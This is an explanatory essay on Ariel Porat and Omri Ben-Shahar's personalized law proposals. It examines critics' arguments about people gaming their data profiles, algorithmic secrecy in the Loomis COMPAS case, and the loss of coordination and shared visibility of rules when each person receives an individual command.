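# Privacy, manipulation and coordination risks in Ariel Porat's personalized law proposals

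## What is personalized law, and which dangers do its own authors see in it?

Personalized law is a proposal to replace uniform legal rules with rules that differ from person to person. A uniform rule sets the same terms for everyone in the same outward circumstances, such as one speed limit for a stretch of road, one drinking age, or one period for returning a purchase. Under personalized law, an algorithm would set each person's speed limit, drinking age or return period from data about that person's traits, history and preferences.

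The idea's main advocates are Ariel Porat, an Israeli scholar of private law (such as contracts, accidents and inheritance) who was president of Tel Aviv University when their book appeared, and Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago. *Personalized Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2021) contains the fullest version of the idea, and three of its twelve chapters cover problems of putting it into practice: loss of coordination, manipulation by the people subject to the rules, and the government's accumulation of personal data.

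### From wills to speed limits

Porat first worked the idea out for default rules, which apply unless the people concerned choose something else. For example, when someone dies without a will, a fixed formula divides the estate, in many places half to the surviving spouse and half to the children. Porat and Lior Strahilevitz, another Chicago law professor, opened their 2014 article *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* with this example and asked why one formula should serve everyone when people who do write wills differ so much.

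The clearest difference is between men and women. In the conference talk *Personalization of the Law*, Porat (2019) reported that American women who leave wills give about 80% of the estate to their children and the rest to their husbands, while men give their children 40%. His explanation is that a widower can father children with a new wife at almost any age, so a mother has more reason to secure her own children's share in advance. The 2014 article instead reports that husbands leave 80% of their estates to their widows and wives leave 40% to their widowers. The gap between the sexes is 40 percentage points in both sources, but the shares themselves differ, so a lawmaker writing the new default would have to find out which are right.

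Separate defaults for men and women would still be crude, so Porat and Strahilevitz also wanted to use wealth, health, occupation, the age of the children and even consumer behavior. They proposed paying a million Americans, whom they called "guinea pigs," a modest sum to study their options and make informed choices. An algorithm would then match each of the other 314 million residents with the most similar people in this sample and use those people's choices to set the resident's default. In Porat's account, people who didn't want their assigned default could write a will, correct a profile that looked wrong, or opt out of personalization altogether.

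The 2014 article covered only rules that people can waive. Porat and Strahilevitz thought personalized terms that nobody could waive were a difficult enough subject to need a separate article, and they doubted that society would have to face it soon. Porat took it up within two years. *Personalizing Negligence Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat 2016) proposed a "reasonable you" to replace the "reasonable person", the imaginary citizen of ordinary prudence against whom courts measure anyone who causes an accident. In its example, a 65-year-old driving at 35 miles per hour hits a child who has run into the street after a ball. Courts now ask whether that speed was safe for the average driver. Under the proposal, a court would look first at drivers of 65, whose reactions may be slower, then at this driver's record, and then at any other data about his reflexes and general carefulness. It could find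 that he was careless to drive at 35 even if that speed would be acceptable for someone younger.

By 2019 the two had extended the argument to mandatory consumer protections, such as the right to cancel a purchase within a set number of days. A confused borrower might get longer to cancel than an experienced online shopper. The 2021 book extends it to criminal penalties, compensation and age limits. In the University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022), Porat explains that such a simple idea came so late because it was mostly not feasible before the data revolution.

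### How a driver would get a personal speed limit

Lawmakers first state the purpose of the speed limit. A rule meant only to prevent accidents would ban driving, so they must also decide how to weigh lost travel time against injuries. The authors leave these decisions to humans, who also choose the data and correct bad patterns in the results.

Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, objects that legislators seldom know their goals and priorities so well in advance. They revise and sometimes drop goals while working out how to achieve them, and a procedure that fixes the weights before statisticians take over doesn't allow this. The objection looks manageable for speed limits, since the goals are few and legislators could adjust the weights after a year of accident figures. It is more serious for something like criminal sentencing, where people disagree about the purpose of the penalty.

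Once the goal is chosen, analysts train an algorithm on past records to find the traits that predict accidents, much as car insurers do when they set premiums. Eyesight, reflexes, experience and medication that causes drowsiness are likely predictors. For each trip, the system then works out the driver's commands from the weather, the road and the driver's data profile, which is the stored information about that person.

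The last step is to tell the driver their personal speed limit. Ben-Shahar described this in *Could personalizing laws make society more just?* (2022), an episode of the podcast Big Brains, using David and Abigail, an imaginary couple whose day the book follows in its introduction. When they get into the car, the screen shows the limit, perhaps adjusted for how well the driver slept according to a Fitbit. An inexperienced driver crossing an unfamiliar city in the rain would see a lower number than a safe, experienced one on a familiar road in sunshine.

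Mayson (2022), in *But What Is Personalized Law?*, argues that personalized rules still generalize in some way, as all rules do. She sees two shifts as new. Lawmakers move from prescribing conduct towards prescribing a social outcome, such as a target level of risk, and people learn more exactly in advance what the rules require of them. David and Abigail have the advantage of knowing their limits before they pull out, while the 65-year-old in the negligence example finds out only after the accident whether 35 was too fast. This advance notice also explains why the scheme needs so much data. A court can gather evidence about one driver after one crash, but a dashboard needs a current profile of every driver before every trip.

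### The precision benefit

The authors favor personalized law because, they argue, a rule fitted to each person achieves the law's purpose better than a rule fitted to the average person. They call this the precision benefit and compare it to custom-made shoes and to medicine based on personal diagnostics. They say it holds for "Any goals, of any law."

Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing from 40 to 35 costs any driver a dollar's worth of time per trip. The slower speed prevents $1.50 of expected harm per trip for a driver with poor eyesight, and 30 cents for a sharp-eyed one. If the two kinds of driver are equally common, slowing down prevents an average of 90 cents of harm, less than the dollar it costs, so the best uniform limit is 40. That limit forgoes a net gain of 50 cents on every trip by a driver with poor eyesight. A uniform limit of 35 would capture that gain but lose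 70 cents on every trip by a sharp-eyed driver. Separate limits would capture the gain without that loss, minus the cost of gathering the data and working out the limits.

Eyesight is an example of what the authors call risk-based personalization, which requires more care from people who create more danger. They also propose skill-based personalization, which requires more from people who are better at using precautions. The same person can have a lighter duty under the first and a heavier one under the second. For example, a driver with good eyesight and a talent for technology might be allowed to drive faster but have to install a complicated safety device that no one else would be required to install.

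Steel, in *Reasonable You*, thinks that courts already personalize for risk more than the authors recognize, because a clumsy person has to take extra precautions to behave like an ordinary careful one. If so, personalizing accident law would gain less than the contrast with the "reasonable person" suggests. Steel also offers an argument for personalization that the authors underuse. If there is a limit to the burden that anyone must bear for the safety of others, a standard based on the average person's burden will push some people past that limit, and a personal standard would treat them more equally.

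Eidenmueller (2022) argues in *Why Personalized Law?* that the precision benefit is a distraction because it leaves open which goals the law should pursue. He thinks the best justification for the project is the utilitarian one of maximizing social welfare, which its authors would then have to defend. The criticism is fair as far as it goes, since precision only helps a rule achieve its goal, and a more precise rule is worse if that goal is bad.

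### Why binding duties raise the stakes

Drivers cannot opt out of a personal speed limit they dislike, the way people can avoid the default division of an estate by writing a will. Errors in personal profiles would also have to be corrected differently. Porat would let people amend a profile that misdescribes their preferences, which makes sense because they know best what they want, but lawmakers could not let drivers amend the reaction times recorded in their own profiles.

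The temptation to cheat grows for the same reason. Porat and Strahilevitz thought strategic behavior was manageable for defaults, partly because a consumer who wants a different term can often ask or pay for it. They warned that going beyond waivable defaults "would magnify the problem". Mistakes in mandatory rules can also harm outsiders. An odd division of an estate hurts the family, but a speed limit set too high can lead to a pedestrian being injured. The government also needs a profile of every driver, unless drivers may choose a uniform limit instead.

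Klass draws a related distinction between tailoring a legal power to the person who holds it and setting different speed limits for drivers based on their histories. Tailored powers serve the people whose data the law uses, but tailored speed limits burden them for the sake of others and so need a stronger justification.

An error in a default can do nearly as much damage as an error in a command when few people change the default. Porat estimates that more than half of people leave no will, so the default inheritance rules apply to most people. He put organ donation at 10% in Germany, where the default is not to donate, and at 90% in Austria, where the default is to donate.

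### The dangers and limits that the authors accept

In *What Is Personalized Law?*, a post for a 2022 Oxford conference on the book, Ben-Shahar names several worries: that personal rules would stigmatize people, disturb social coordination, discourage self-improvement and innovation, or let governments hide perverse policies in individual commands that the public cannot easily see.

Three of the book's chapters cover practical dangers. People often rely on others following the same rule, such as keeping to one side of the road, and personalized rules could disrupt that. Ben-Shahar and Porat describe three kinds of manipulation, in which people neglect or distort their own skills, pretend to have traits they lack, or use someone else's more favorable command. Ben-Shahar told Big Brains that he and Porat expect the problem of personal data in government hands to be difficult to resolve. Two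 other chapters cover discrimination and equal protection. There, Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that weighing many traits at once avoids treating people merely as members of a group, but they concede that biased data can perpetuate old injustices.

They also accept limits on scope. Ben-Shahar considers public and constitutional law a poor fit because the rights it protects are worth far more to society than to the individuals who hold them. This is hard to reconcile with Eidenmueller's account of the book, which lists even voting rights among the things the authors say law could personalize. Ben-Shahar also finds it hard to personalize laws that protect reputation, relationships, family life, privacy and mental health, because the information is sensitive and difficult to verify. The same problem affects data outside his list, such as how well David slept, which is also sensitive and which the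 government would struggle to verify because it couldn't easily tell who wore the watch.

In 2019 Porat proposed starting with the easiest cases. After the book came out, he told the University of Chicago Law School that adoption "has to be gradual, step by step", and should keep to fields with reliable, relevant information on how people differ. Ben-Shahar adds that early versions could be crude. A state might have three drinking ages, or a lender might tailor its warnings to the education level a borrower has already stated on the loan application. Such schemes give up some precision but need far less data.

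A few personalized rules already exist, such as Finland's traffic fines, which depend on the offender's daily income. According to Tor (2024), in *Personalized Behavioral Regulation Is Here*, the most developed and widely implemented form of personalized law is the personalized nudge, which steers people mainly through psychology, without bans, mandates or taxes. Personalized law is therefore most developed where people can still choose otherwise. This fits Porat's advice, but for the same reason, success with nudges is weak evidence about how well a personalized speed limit that police enforce would work.

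Whether a system with these dangers is worth having depends on the alternative. In *Moving Toward Personalized Law*, Coglianese (2022) argues that personalized law need not be perfect, only better than today's rules, which cover some cases they should not and miss others they should cover. Ben-Shahar reasons the same way about roads. If traffic accidents kill 40,000 people a year, a data-driven regime that cut deaths by 30% would save 12,000 lives a year. The 30% is his supposition, and nobody has measured it. The comparison must also count the advantages of uniform rules. A posted speed limit ignores real differences between drivers, but it gives them no reason to fake how much they slept, and the government can post it without keeping a file on anyone.

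## Would people game their data profiles, and would secret algorithms stop them?

A driver whose speed limit depends on how well they slept has a reason to let a better sleeper wear their sleep-tracking watch. *Manipulation* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2021), the tenth chapter of their book, describes three forms of this kind of manipulation. It argues that the problem is minor because each trait usually has only a small effect on any one command, and because lawmakers can use data that people can't manipulate where manipulation could matter more.

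### Three ways to get a better command

Distorted investment occurs when people change their real traits, or decline to improve them, to get a lighter duty. Suppose courts required more care from doctors with better technical skills. A surgeon considering a course in a new technique would know that completing it would raise the standard she must meet and her risk of losing a lawsuit. If she couldn't charge more afterwards, she might skip the course, and her patients would lose the benefit of the training.

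This problem arises mainly with skill-based personalization. Risk-based personalization can have the opposite effect, because a driver whose speed limit rises with a safer record has an extra reason to drive safely.

Pretending changes a person's data profile without changing their traits. In his 2019 talk, Porat described lenders who had noticed that people who put pads under their furniture to protect wooden floors are also careful about repaying loans. He jokingly advised his audience to spend $2 on pads before applying for a loan, then told them not to bother, because lenders can't use such a signal once people know about it. Careless borrowers can buy pads too, so lenders can no longer use the purchase to identify careful ones.

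People already fake traits to benefit from rules that treat groups differently. American students with certain disabilities get extra time on exams, which would help other students too. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021), in *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, cite reports of psychological evaluations costing $3,000 to $10,000 and of a student who was told to "be stupid" during one. At those prices, wealthier families have a better chance of gaming the rule.

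In arbitrage, people use someone else's more favorable command. A shopper with a short cancellation period could ask a relative with a longer one to buy a television, or pay a stranger to do it. With personal drinking ages, a 19-year-old allowed to buy beer could buy it for a 20-year-old who isn't.

### Incentive compatibility and the factory example

Barry and his co-authors argue that a personalized rule works as designed only if it is incentive compatible, meaning that nobody has a reason to misreport, fake or change their traits to get better treatment. In their example, Bob needs a liver transplant under a system that measures everyone's health perfectly and moves sicker patients up the queue. He drinks a bottle of champagne to make his liver worse, and everyone he overtakes waits longer. A queue ordered by date of request would match livers to need less well, but it would give Bob no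 reason to drink.

In their factory example, a firm can choose between two designs that pollute equally, and cleaning up the pollution is worth $500,000 to society with either design. A regulator who personalizes the duty will require cleanup only where it costs less than $500,000.

| | Easy-to-clean factory | Hard-to-clean factory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Cost of cleaning | $300,000 | $900,000 |
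| Firm's total if only the easy-to-clean factory must clean | $1,300,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Firm's total if both must clean | $1,300,000 | $2,000,000 |

Under the personalized duty, the firm saves $200,000 by building the hard-to-clean factory. This costs society $1.6 million: $1.1 million for construction and $500,000 in pollution. The easy-to-clean factory would have cost $1.3 million including cleanup, so society is $300,000 worse off. A uniform duty to clean leads the firm to build the easy-to-clean factory.

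The personalized duty works better for factories that already exist. Cleaning an old, hard-to-clean factory would cost $900,000 for a benefit of $500,000, so exempting its owner avoids waste. Personalization therefore works well when people can no longer change the relevant trait, but badly when they are still choosing it.

Barry and colleagues point out that a tax on pollution would also lead firms to build the easy-to-clean design. If the tax equals the harm, the hard-to-clean factory costs a firm $1.6 million instead of $1.1 million, and the owner of an old one pays the $500,000 tax instead of spending $900,000 on cleaning. This uniform tax gets the right result in both cases without the regulator needing to know any firm's cleaning costs. But someone must be able to measure the harm, and a factory's emissions are much easier to measure than the danger from a tired driver.

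Barry and colleagues expect personalized law to be a valuable tool, and the risk of gaming does not make it worse in general. They think finer distinctions give people more reason to misrepresent themselves, because there are more outcomes to aim for and a small change in the data can be enough to reach a better one. But the same technology may also detect more misrepresentation, so the total amount could rise or fall.

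### Do the authors' four remedies work?

In the chapter's headings, Ben-Shahar and Porat list four ways to restrain manipulation: using immutable characteristics, using hypothetical characteristics, using large numbers of characteristics and commands, and preventing arbitrage.

Basing rules on immutable traits, such as age, is the simplest remedy because people can't change them and would struggle to fake them. But the law forbids decision makers to use many of these traits. Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and it had statistics on the sexes' drinking habits to support the difference. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1976. DNA is also hard to alter and can help predict disease and some behavior. But the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic test results to price coverage, and employers from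 using genetic information in hiring, firing and promotion. The act isn't aimed at lawmakers setting speed limits, but Barry and colleagues take it as a sign that personalized rules based on such traits would meet resistance.

Age is the most promising of the traits that nobody can change, since the law already sets minimum ages for drinking and for driving. But a speed limit based on age alone would treat all 65-year-old drivers alike, so lawmakers who used only unchangeable traits would lose much of the precision that personalized law offers.

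Some changeable traits are hard to fake in one direction. Barry and colleagues observe that students with high grades are happy to show employers their transcripts, because high grades help them and are easy to verify. Similarly, a driver with poor eyesight will struggle to pass a supervised eye test, but a driver with good eyesight can easily fail one on purpose. Testing can therefore stop people from gaming a speed limit that rewards good eyesight. It does little to stop them from gaming a rule that lightens the duties of less skilled people, and such a rule also discourages training.

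Under the second remedy, hypothetical traits, the law judges people by the traits they would have had if the law had given them no reason to change. In the factory example, inspectors would work out which firms chose the hard-to-clean design to escape the duty and make them clean anyway. Those firms would then pay $2 million instead of $1.3 million, so they would gain nothing by choosing that design. Barry and colleagues doubt that inspectors could identify these firms reliably, because a firm that expects an investigation will make its reasons look as innocent as possible.

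Even a regulator who knew the truth might be unwilling to act on it. Bob could die if the regulator refused to count the damage from his champagne. Barry and colleagues also imagine a surgeon, Dr. Garcia, in a city whose traffic system gives priority to people in a hurry. She leaves home late so that the system will clear the road for her. She can safely ignore any threat to punish her by holding her back, because her patient would suffer if the traffic authority carried it out.

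The remedy looks more workable for the surgeon who skips the course. Courts could hold her to the skills that surgeons with her background usually acquire, so she would gain nothing by avoiding training. But that standard would treat surgeons of similar background alike even if their abilities differed, which would bring it closer to the uniform rule.

The third remedy is to base each command on dozens of traits, so that faking one changes little, and to use each trait in many commands, so that a lie that helps with one command may hurt with another. For example, a driver who pretends to be clumsy might escape a duty to install a complicated safety device but get a lower speed limit.

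This is a good argument against occasional, amateur pretending, but even a small benefit can exceed its cost. If $2 worth of pads saved a borrower $20 in interest, plenty of borrowers would buy them. A single trait could also matter a lot in the cruder early versions of personalized law that Ben-Shahar suggests. In a state with only three drinking ages, altering one fact might move a teenager to a different one.

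The argument is even weaker for intermediaries, who can alter many people's data at once. In the example that Barry and colleagues use most, an algorithm assigns the better of two artificial joints to patients with active lifestyles. A doctor who thinks everyone deserves the better joint could organize hikes for all her patients, choose tests that favor them, or report rosier results for those who received it. A company that could improve 10,000 customers' profiles by $20 each would have $200,000 worth of benefits to sell. Barry and colleagues note that the biggest disability fraud prosecutions had involved gatekeepers and service providers.

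Porat and Strahilevitz had offered a different reassurance in 2014, arguing that pretending is burdensome because people have to buy products they don't need or take up hobbies they don't enjoy, and that the pretense gets harder to keep up over time. However, they were writing only about default rules and expected gaming to be a bigger problem with binding ones. Barry and colleagues reply that these burdens deter some people, but those who go ahead still have to bear them.

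Pretending can be wasteful even when it fails. Barry and colleagues imagine an income tax with lower rates for people who would otherwise work less. Jane, a piano teacher, can charge $50 for a lesson and would teach for as little as $20 after tax. At a 40% tax rate she would keep $30, so she would normally teach. If she turns the lesson down to look sensitive to tax, she loses the $10 difference between what she would keep and the least she would accept, the government loses $20 in tax, and the student loses a lesson. An algorithm that detects the trick can deny Jane the lower rate, but it doesn't bring back the lesson.

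The fourth remedy, preventing arbitrage, works best where the law can tie a right to a person. A store could let only the original buyer cancel a purchase, and a computer could require the buyer's own access code. Neither measure would stop a relative from buying a television as a favor and returning it if asked. Arbitrage is easier to prevent with cars that can verify who is driving, but the government or the manufacturer would then have to record who drives which car and when.

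### Would secrecy stop the gaming?

Porat and Strahilevitz also offered the reassurance in 2014 that much predictive software is proprietary, so people would find it hard to work out which traits to fake. The furniture pads example supports this argument up to a point, since the signal was useful to lenders only while borrowers were unaware of it.

People try to game companies' algorithms even when the algorithms are secret. Barry and colleagues report that website owners and sellers spend tens of billions of dollars a year to get better treatment from the algorithms of Google, Amazon and Facebook. In one case, a backyard shed that had never served a customer became TripAdvisor's top-rated restaurant in London. Shoppers browsed Amazon without buying, and riders requested Uber trips and canceled them on seeing the price, to look unwilling to pay more. Uber denies setting different prices for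 individual riders. These examples, drawn largely from press reports, are good evidence that people try such tricks, but not of how many do so or how much they save.

People have growing opportunities to game their data profiles. In *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, Haggai Porat (2026), a different scholar from Ariel Porat, writes that pricing based on customers' past behavior is becoming the main form of price discrimination as AI spreads. Unlike with discrimination by race or sex, he writes, customers can strategically change their behavior to influence what they pay. Many people may therefore have practice managing their data before a government gives them a personal speed limit.

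A government might find it harder than a company to keep an algorithm secret. Barry and colleagues suggest that people could reverse-engineer one by submitting large numbers of hypothetical cases and comparing the answers. Personal speed limits would make this easy, because the car has to display the limit before each trip so that the driver can obey it. Drivers could change one thing at a time, see whether their limit changed, and share the results online.

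Even if the algorithm stays secret, the secrecy can cause problems. People may act on weak guesses about how it works if the prize is large enough, and many will guess wrong. Barry and colleagues describe Alex, a keen rock climber whom the algorithm would give the better joint anyway. Because she doesn't know this, she buys a Fitbit, joins a gym and registers for a marathon, which may damage her knee further. Professionals may also come to distrust one another. A doctor who suspects that her colleagues exaggerate their patients' recoveries may start exaggerating too, so that her own patients don't lose out, and this makes the data less accurate.

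### What Loomis could not see

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge decisions about them. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's program for predicting reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. His scores were high risk on all three of the program's scales.

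The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when he ruled out probation. The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis could see his scores but not how COMPAS had calculated them. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the program's developer said he hadn't designed it for sentencing and refused to disclose the "trade secret" algorithm. A defense expert testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

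Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process because he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. They reasoned that other factors independently supported the sentence, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. In future cases, judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must receive written warnings about the program's limitations. Barry and colleagues quote two commentators who find this puzzling, because there is little point in using a score that makes no difference, and using one that does raises the due process question again.

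The court's reasoning would not help a government that wanted to keep personalized rules secret. Loomis's judge could point to his crime and his record as separate grounds for the sentence, but a personal speed limit has none, because the algorithm's output is the rule. A driver fined for exceeding that limit would have a stronger complaint than Loomis did about being unable to check the calculation.

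Northpointe was protecting a commercial secret, and it isn't clear that secrecy did much to prevent gaming. Defendants can't change their past convictions, even if they know how much these count. COMPAS also uses answers to questions such as whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and most defendants could guess which answer looks better. Secrecy does more to prevent gaming of signals like the furniture pads, because people wouldn't guess how they relate to the outcome. People are also least able to challenge such signals, because they wouldn't think to check that part of their profile for errors.

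Arkansas began using an algorithm to allocate care to people receiving benefits, and some who lost care sued. In court, their lawyer asked the president of the organization that designed the software to apply the algorithm to one of them. While doing so, he realized that the state had used the wrong calculation, and the state agreed to restore that person's earlier level of care. Barry and colleagues point out that most people couldn't have found the error by reading the source code. A similar demonstration would give drivers a practical way to check their limits, but after enough demonstrations they would also know how to raise those limits.

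## Can people coordinate when nobody knows anyone else's rule?

American drivers keep right because they expect everyone else to keep right, and they expect this because the rule is public. A driver who would be more comfortable on the left gains nothing by driving there against oncoming traffic. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, use this example to explain the focal point theory of legal compliance. In a new society with no driving customs, people would obey a rule to drive on the right mainly to avoid collisions, rather than out of fear of punishment or respect for the authorities.

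The rule of keeping right works because it gives drivers the same expectation about one another. Private messages would do this badly, even if they were identical, because Abigail would know that she had to keep right but not what the driver coming towards her had been told. Under personalized law, the messages could also differ.

Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that the rule about which side of the road to drive on must stay uniform. The Oxford law professor Timothy Endicott, in *Law is Impersonal* (2022), quotes them calling it the "canonical" example and saying that it would be "a disaster" to let some people drive on the left. It is harder to say how many other rules also need to be uniform.

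### How much uniformity different rules need

The rule about which side of the road to drive on exists only to get everyone on the same side, and either side would do. Speed limits have another purpose, but it still helps if drivers travel at similar speeds. Suppose one driver has a personal limit of 30 miles per hour and another, with a limit of 40, sets out 30 seconds later on the same single-lane road. The slower car has a lead of a quarter of a mile, and the faster one catches it after driving one mile. The faster driver must then either slow to 30 and stop saving time, or overtake, which adds a new danger.

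So the value of one driver's personal limit depends on who else is on the road. An algorithm could account for this by setting a narrower range of limits where passing is difficult, but that would lose some of the benefit of precision.

Inheritance defaults need hardly any uniformity. Heirs may plan around them, but strangers don't need to know how the law would divide someone's estate. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, oppose personalizing these rules for a reason unrelated to coordination. They argue that a will is an act for which its author takes responsibility, and that inheritance law does not exist to satisfy preferences. When there is no will, lawmakers may reasonably care more about providing for children or keeping a family in its home. This is a good reason not to assume that the best default is always the one the dead person would have chosen, but it is a weaker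 objection to personalized defaults as such, because people could still write wills and lawmakers could design the algorithm to weigh the children's needs.

Coordination sometimes requires people to act differently. Endicott and Yeung point out that traffic jams often form because too many drivers choose the same popular route. A smart traffic system could spread drivers over several routes, and could give east-west traffic a longer green light when those lanes are likely to be busy. They see nothing wrong with this, because the choice of which direction gets the green light at a given moment raises no question of justice.

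Traffic lights can give drivers different instructions and still coordinate them, because each driver can work out the others' signals from her own. A driver with a green light can infer that the cross traffic has a red one. But if Abigail's dashboard shows a personal speed limit of 35, she can't tell from that whether the car behind her has a limit of 30 or 45.

### Four ways in which people depend on one another's rules

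In *Coordination*, the ninth chapter of their book, Ben-Shahar and Porat divide the subject into group activity, individual acts, information and participation.

Group activities are difficult to coordinate when members have different permissions. If the law set a maximum working day for each person, five members of a six-person crew might be allowed to work ten hours and the sixth only seven. The crew would then have to stop after seven hours or continue without the sixth member. An employer could rearrange shifts, but a calculation that considered each worker separately would leave out the cost of doing so.

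Coordination of individual acts involves people who have no common project but can get in one another's way, as drivers do. The authors would not personalize which side of the road people drive on. They can't solve the problem that way for speed limits, which are one of their main examples of what personalized law could improve.

People often base their own decisions on the rules that apply to others, so they need to know what those rules are. Uniform rules help trade, litigation and traffic run smoothly, according to the University of Chicago Law School's feature on the book. A shop with one 14-day return period can print it on every receipt. If each customer had a personal return period, the shop would have to look it up. Lawyers would have a similar problem when advising a client whether to settle, because a verdict about one driver's duty of care would be a poorer guide to the next driver's.

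Software could handle the shop's lookups, but the answers would reveal information about the customers. Ben-Shahar would give longer periods to people who are less educated, poorer or more prone to cognitive errors, so a cashier who saw an unusually long period could guess why the customer had it. Sharing people's commands with those who deal with them makes coordination easier but exposes facts many people would rather keep private.

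Some activities, such as voting, are valuable partly because everyone takes part on the same terms. If some people had a full vote and others had a lesser one, they would not be taking part as equals, even if everyone knew exactly who had which.

### Is a personal command easier to know than a uniform one?

In their eleventh chapter, Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that in important areas people may often find a personalized command easier to know than a uniform one. Many uniform rules are as vague as the duty to take reasonable care, and a personalized speed limit shown on the dashboard is much clearer.

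In *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett use the word "microdirective" for a specific instruction that an algorithm derives from a general objective and sends to a person who needs it. For example, the full rule behind a smart traffic light would be too complex for drivers to understand, because it depends on traffic patterns, the weather, the time of day, nearby vehicles and much else, but drivers see only red or green. Casey and Niblett therefore expect personalized law to appear first in fields where computers can easily gather complex information, process it in time and reduce it to a simple message.

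Alcohol limits provide some of the best support for the authors' claim. Endicott and Yeung observe that a uniform blood alcohol limit helps police officers, who carry breathalyzers, but is not very useful to drivers because most people in a bar don't know their blood alcohol level. A system that assessed a person's driving and warned them when they were impaired would be easier to follow. Endicott and Yeung generally oppose personalized law, but they say their argument does not rule out such a system.

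The claim is much less convincing where the uniform rule is already precise. A driver can read a posted limit of 35 as easily as a personalized limit on a dashboard. The sign also works for visitors, people in old cars and anyone whose device has failed.

Lawmakers may also have reasons not to reveal a command before people act. Casey and Niblett suggest that in fields such as tax, where people look for loopholes, the government could set the rule in advance but reveal what it requires only after the taxpayer has acted. They recognize that this leaves taxpayers uncertain, and recommend it only where evasion is the bigger worry. This would make the rule harder to game, but it would remove the advantage that Ben-Shahar and Porat claim for personal commands.

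The main weakness of their answer to the coordination problem is that it addresses only people's knowledge of their own rules. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross needs to estimate how fast approaching cars will be going. A posted limit helps, even though some drivers exceed it. If each driver has a private limit, the pedestrian can only judge their speed by watching them, and a witness to an accident cannot tell whether the driver was speeding.

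Cars could display their drivers' speed limits on the outside, much as learner plates warn others about inexperienced drivers. This would help other people predict what a car will do. But if a neighbor's displayed limit dropped from 40 to 25 overnight, everyone on the street could speculate about drink, illness or medication. Ben-Shahar himself lists stigma as one of the dangers.

Another option is to personalize the penalty and keep the required conduct uniform. Casey and Niblett mention personalized fines as one form the idea could take. If every driver had to stay below 35 but the fine varied with income, pedestrians and other drivers could rely on the limit as they do now. Lawmakers would give up the safety gain from making riskier drivers go more slowly, except to the extent that higher fines made people more careful.

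### Rules that shift when nothing about the person has changed

The command a person sees on a dashboard may be less stable than it looks. Talia Gillis's *Unstable Personalized Law* (2024) shows that small changes to the data used to train a credit model can change a borrower's risk score, even though the model's overall accuracy stays about the same. A rule tied to the score would then change too.

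Suppose a model sorts 1,000 drivers into high and low risk and gets 900 right. After analysts retrain it on slightly different records, it again gets 900 right, but only 40 of its 100 mistakes involve the same drivers as before. The retrained model corrects 60 of the old mistakes but makes 60 new ones. Its accuracy is still 90%, yet 120 drivers have a new classification, and perhaps a new speed limit, even though the drivers themselves haven't changed.

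This may not matter much for a single trip, since the dashboard would show the current limit, but it matters more for long-term decisions. Someone considering a delivery job needs to know whether they will still be allowed to drive at 40 next year. People would also find it harder to learn from experience what to expect of a spouse, an employee or a regular customer.

Lawmakers could update the model only once a year, or change a person's command only when the score moves by more than a set amount. Either measure would make rules steadier but would leave some known errors in place for longer. Gillis accepts that some error is unavoidable in any prediction, and her demonstration concerns credit scores, so the size of the problem for speed limits is unknown. She also notes that the choices a model's designers make can lead to different rules from the outset. Two competent teams could give the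 same driver different limits, which makes it harder to claim that either limit is the right one for that driver.

### Who would notice an injustice?

People use shared rules to predict what others will do and to judge how others are treated. Alexander Stremitzer (2024) argues in *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* that uniform rules make injustice easier to detect, while personalization weakens both the social enforcement of rights and legal activism.

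A scene from the book's imagined day with David and Abigail, included there for another purpose, illustrates the problem. David gets a $97 parking ticket and remembers that an acquaintance paid $39 in the same neighborhood. He concludes that the acquaintance earns much less. He may be right, but he would probably reach the same conclusion if the system had his income wrong. Under a uniform fine of $39, he would know that $97 was a mistake.

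Bystanders would also find it harder to help enforce personalized rules. When everyone has 14 days to return a purchase, any customer in line can correct a clerk who refuses a return on the tenth day. If return periods were personal, the other customers wouldn't know whether the clerk was right. It would also be harder for campaigners to organize people around a common complaint, because each person's complaint would be slightly different.

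Ben-Shahar and Porat can reply that the statistical methods would be transparent, which they count among the strengths of personalized law. Analysts could examine thousands of commands and find patterns that no bystander would see, such as longer return periods going mostly to people who don't need them. This would improve on today's rules, whose unequal effects often go unnoticed. But detecting injustice would then fall to specialists with access to the data instead of ordinary people, and a specialist studying averages could easily miss the error in David's ticket.

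Mayson raises a less practical concern, that personalized law might deprive people of the communal experience of complying with shared rules. She says the book does not address this at length. Waiting at a red light late at night, or observing the same water restrictions as the neighbors during a drought, can make people feel part of a common effort. If each household had its own water allowance, people would have less reason to see their neighbors' restraint as equal to their own.

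Nobody knows how much this experience is worth, and its value surely varies between rules. Few people feel any fellowship because the same inheritance formula applies to them. Ben-Shahar also doubts that formally equal rules put people in the same position. He cites the French writer Anatole France, who mocked laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A rich person who obeys such a law shares no hardship with a homeless person. Mayson's point is strongest where obeying the rule burdens people about equally.

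### Voting, medicine and the scope of the proposal

Endicott and Yeung reject the comparison between personalized law and personalized medicine. They argue that medical care aims to treat a particular patient, so uniform treatment has no therapeutic value of its own. Doctors may prescribe a standard dose because they lack the time or information to do better, but they would normally prefer the right dose for each patient. Law, by contrast, aims to order a community, and it often aims for uniformity.

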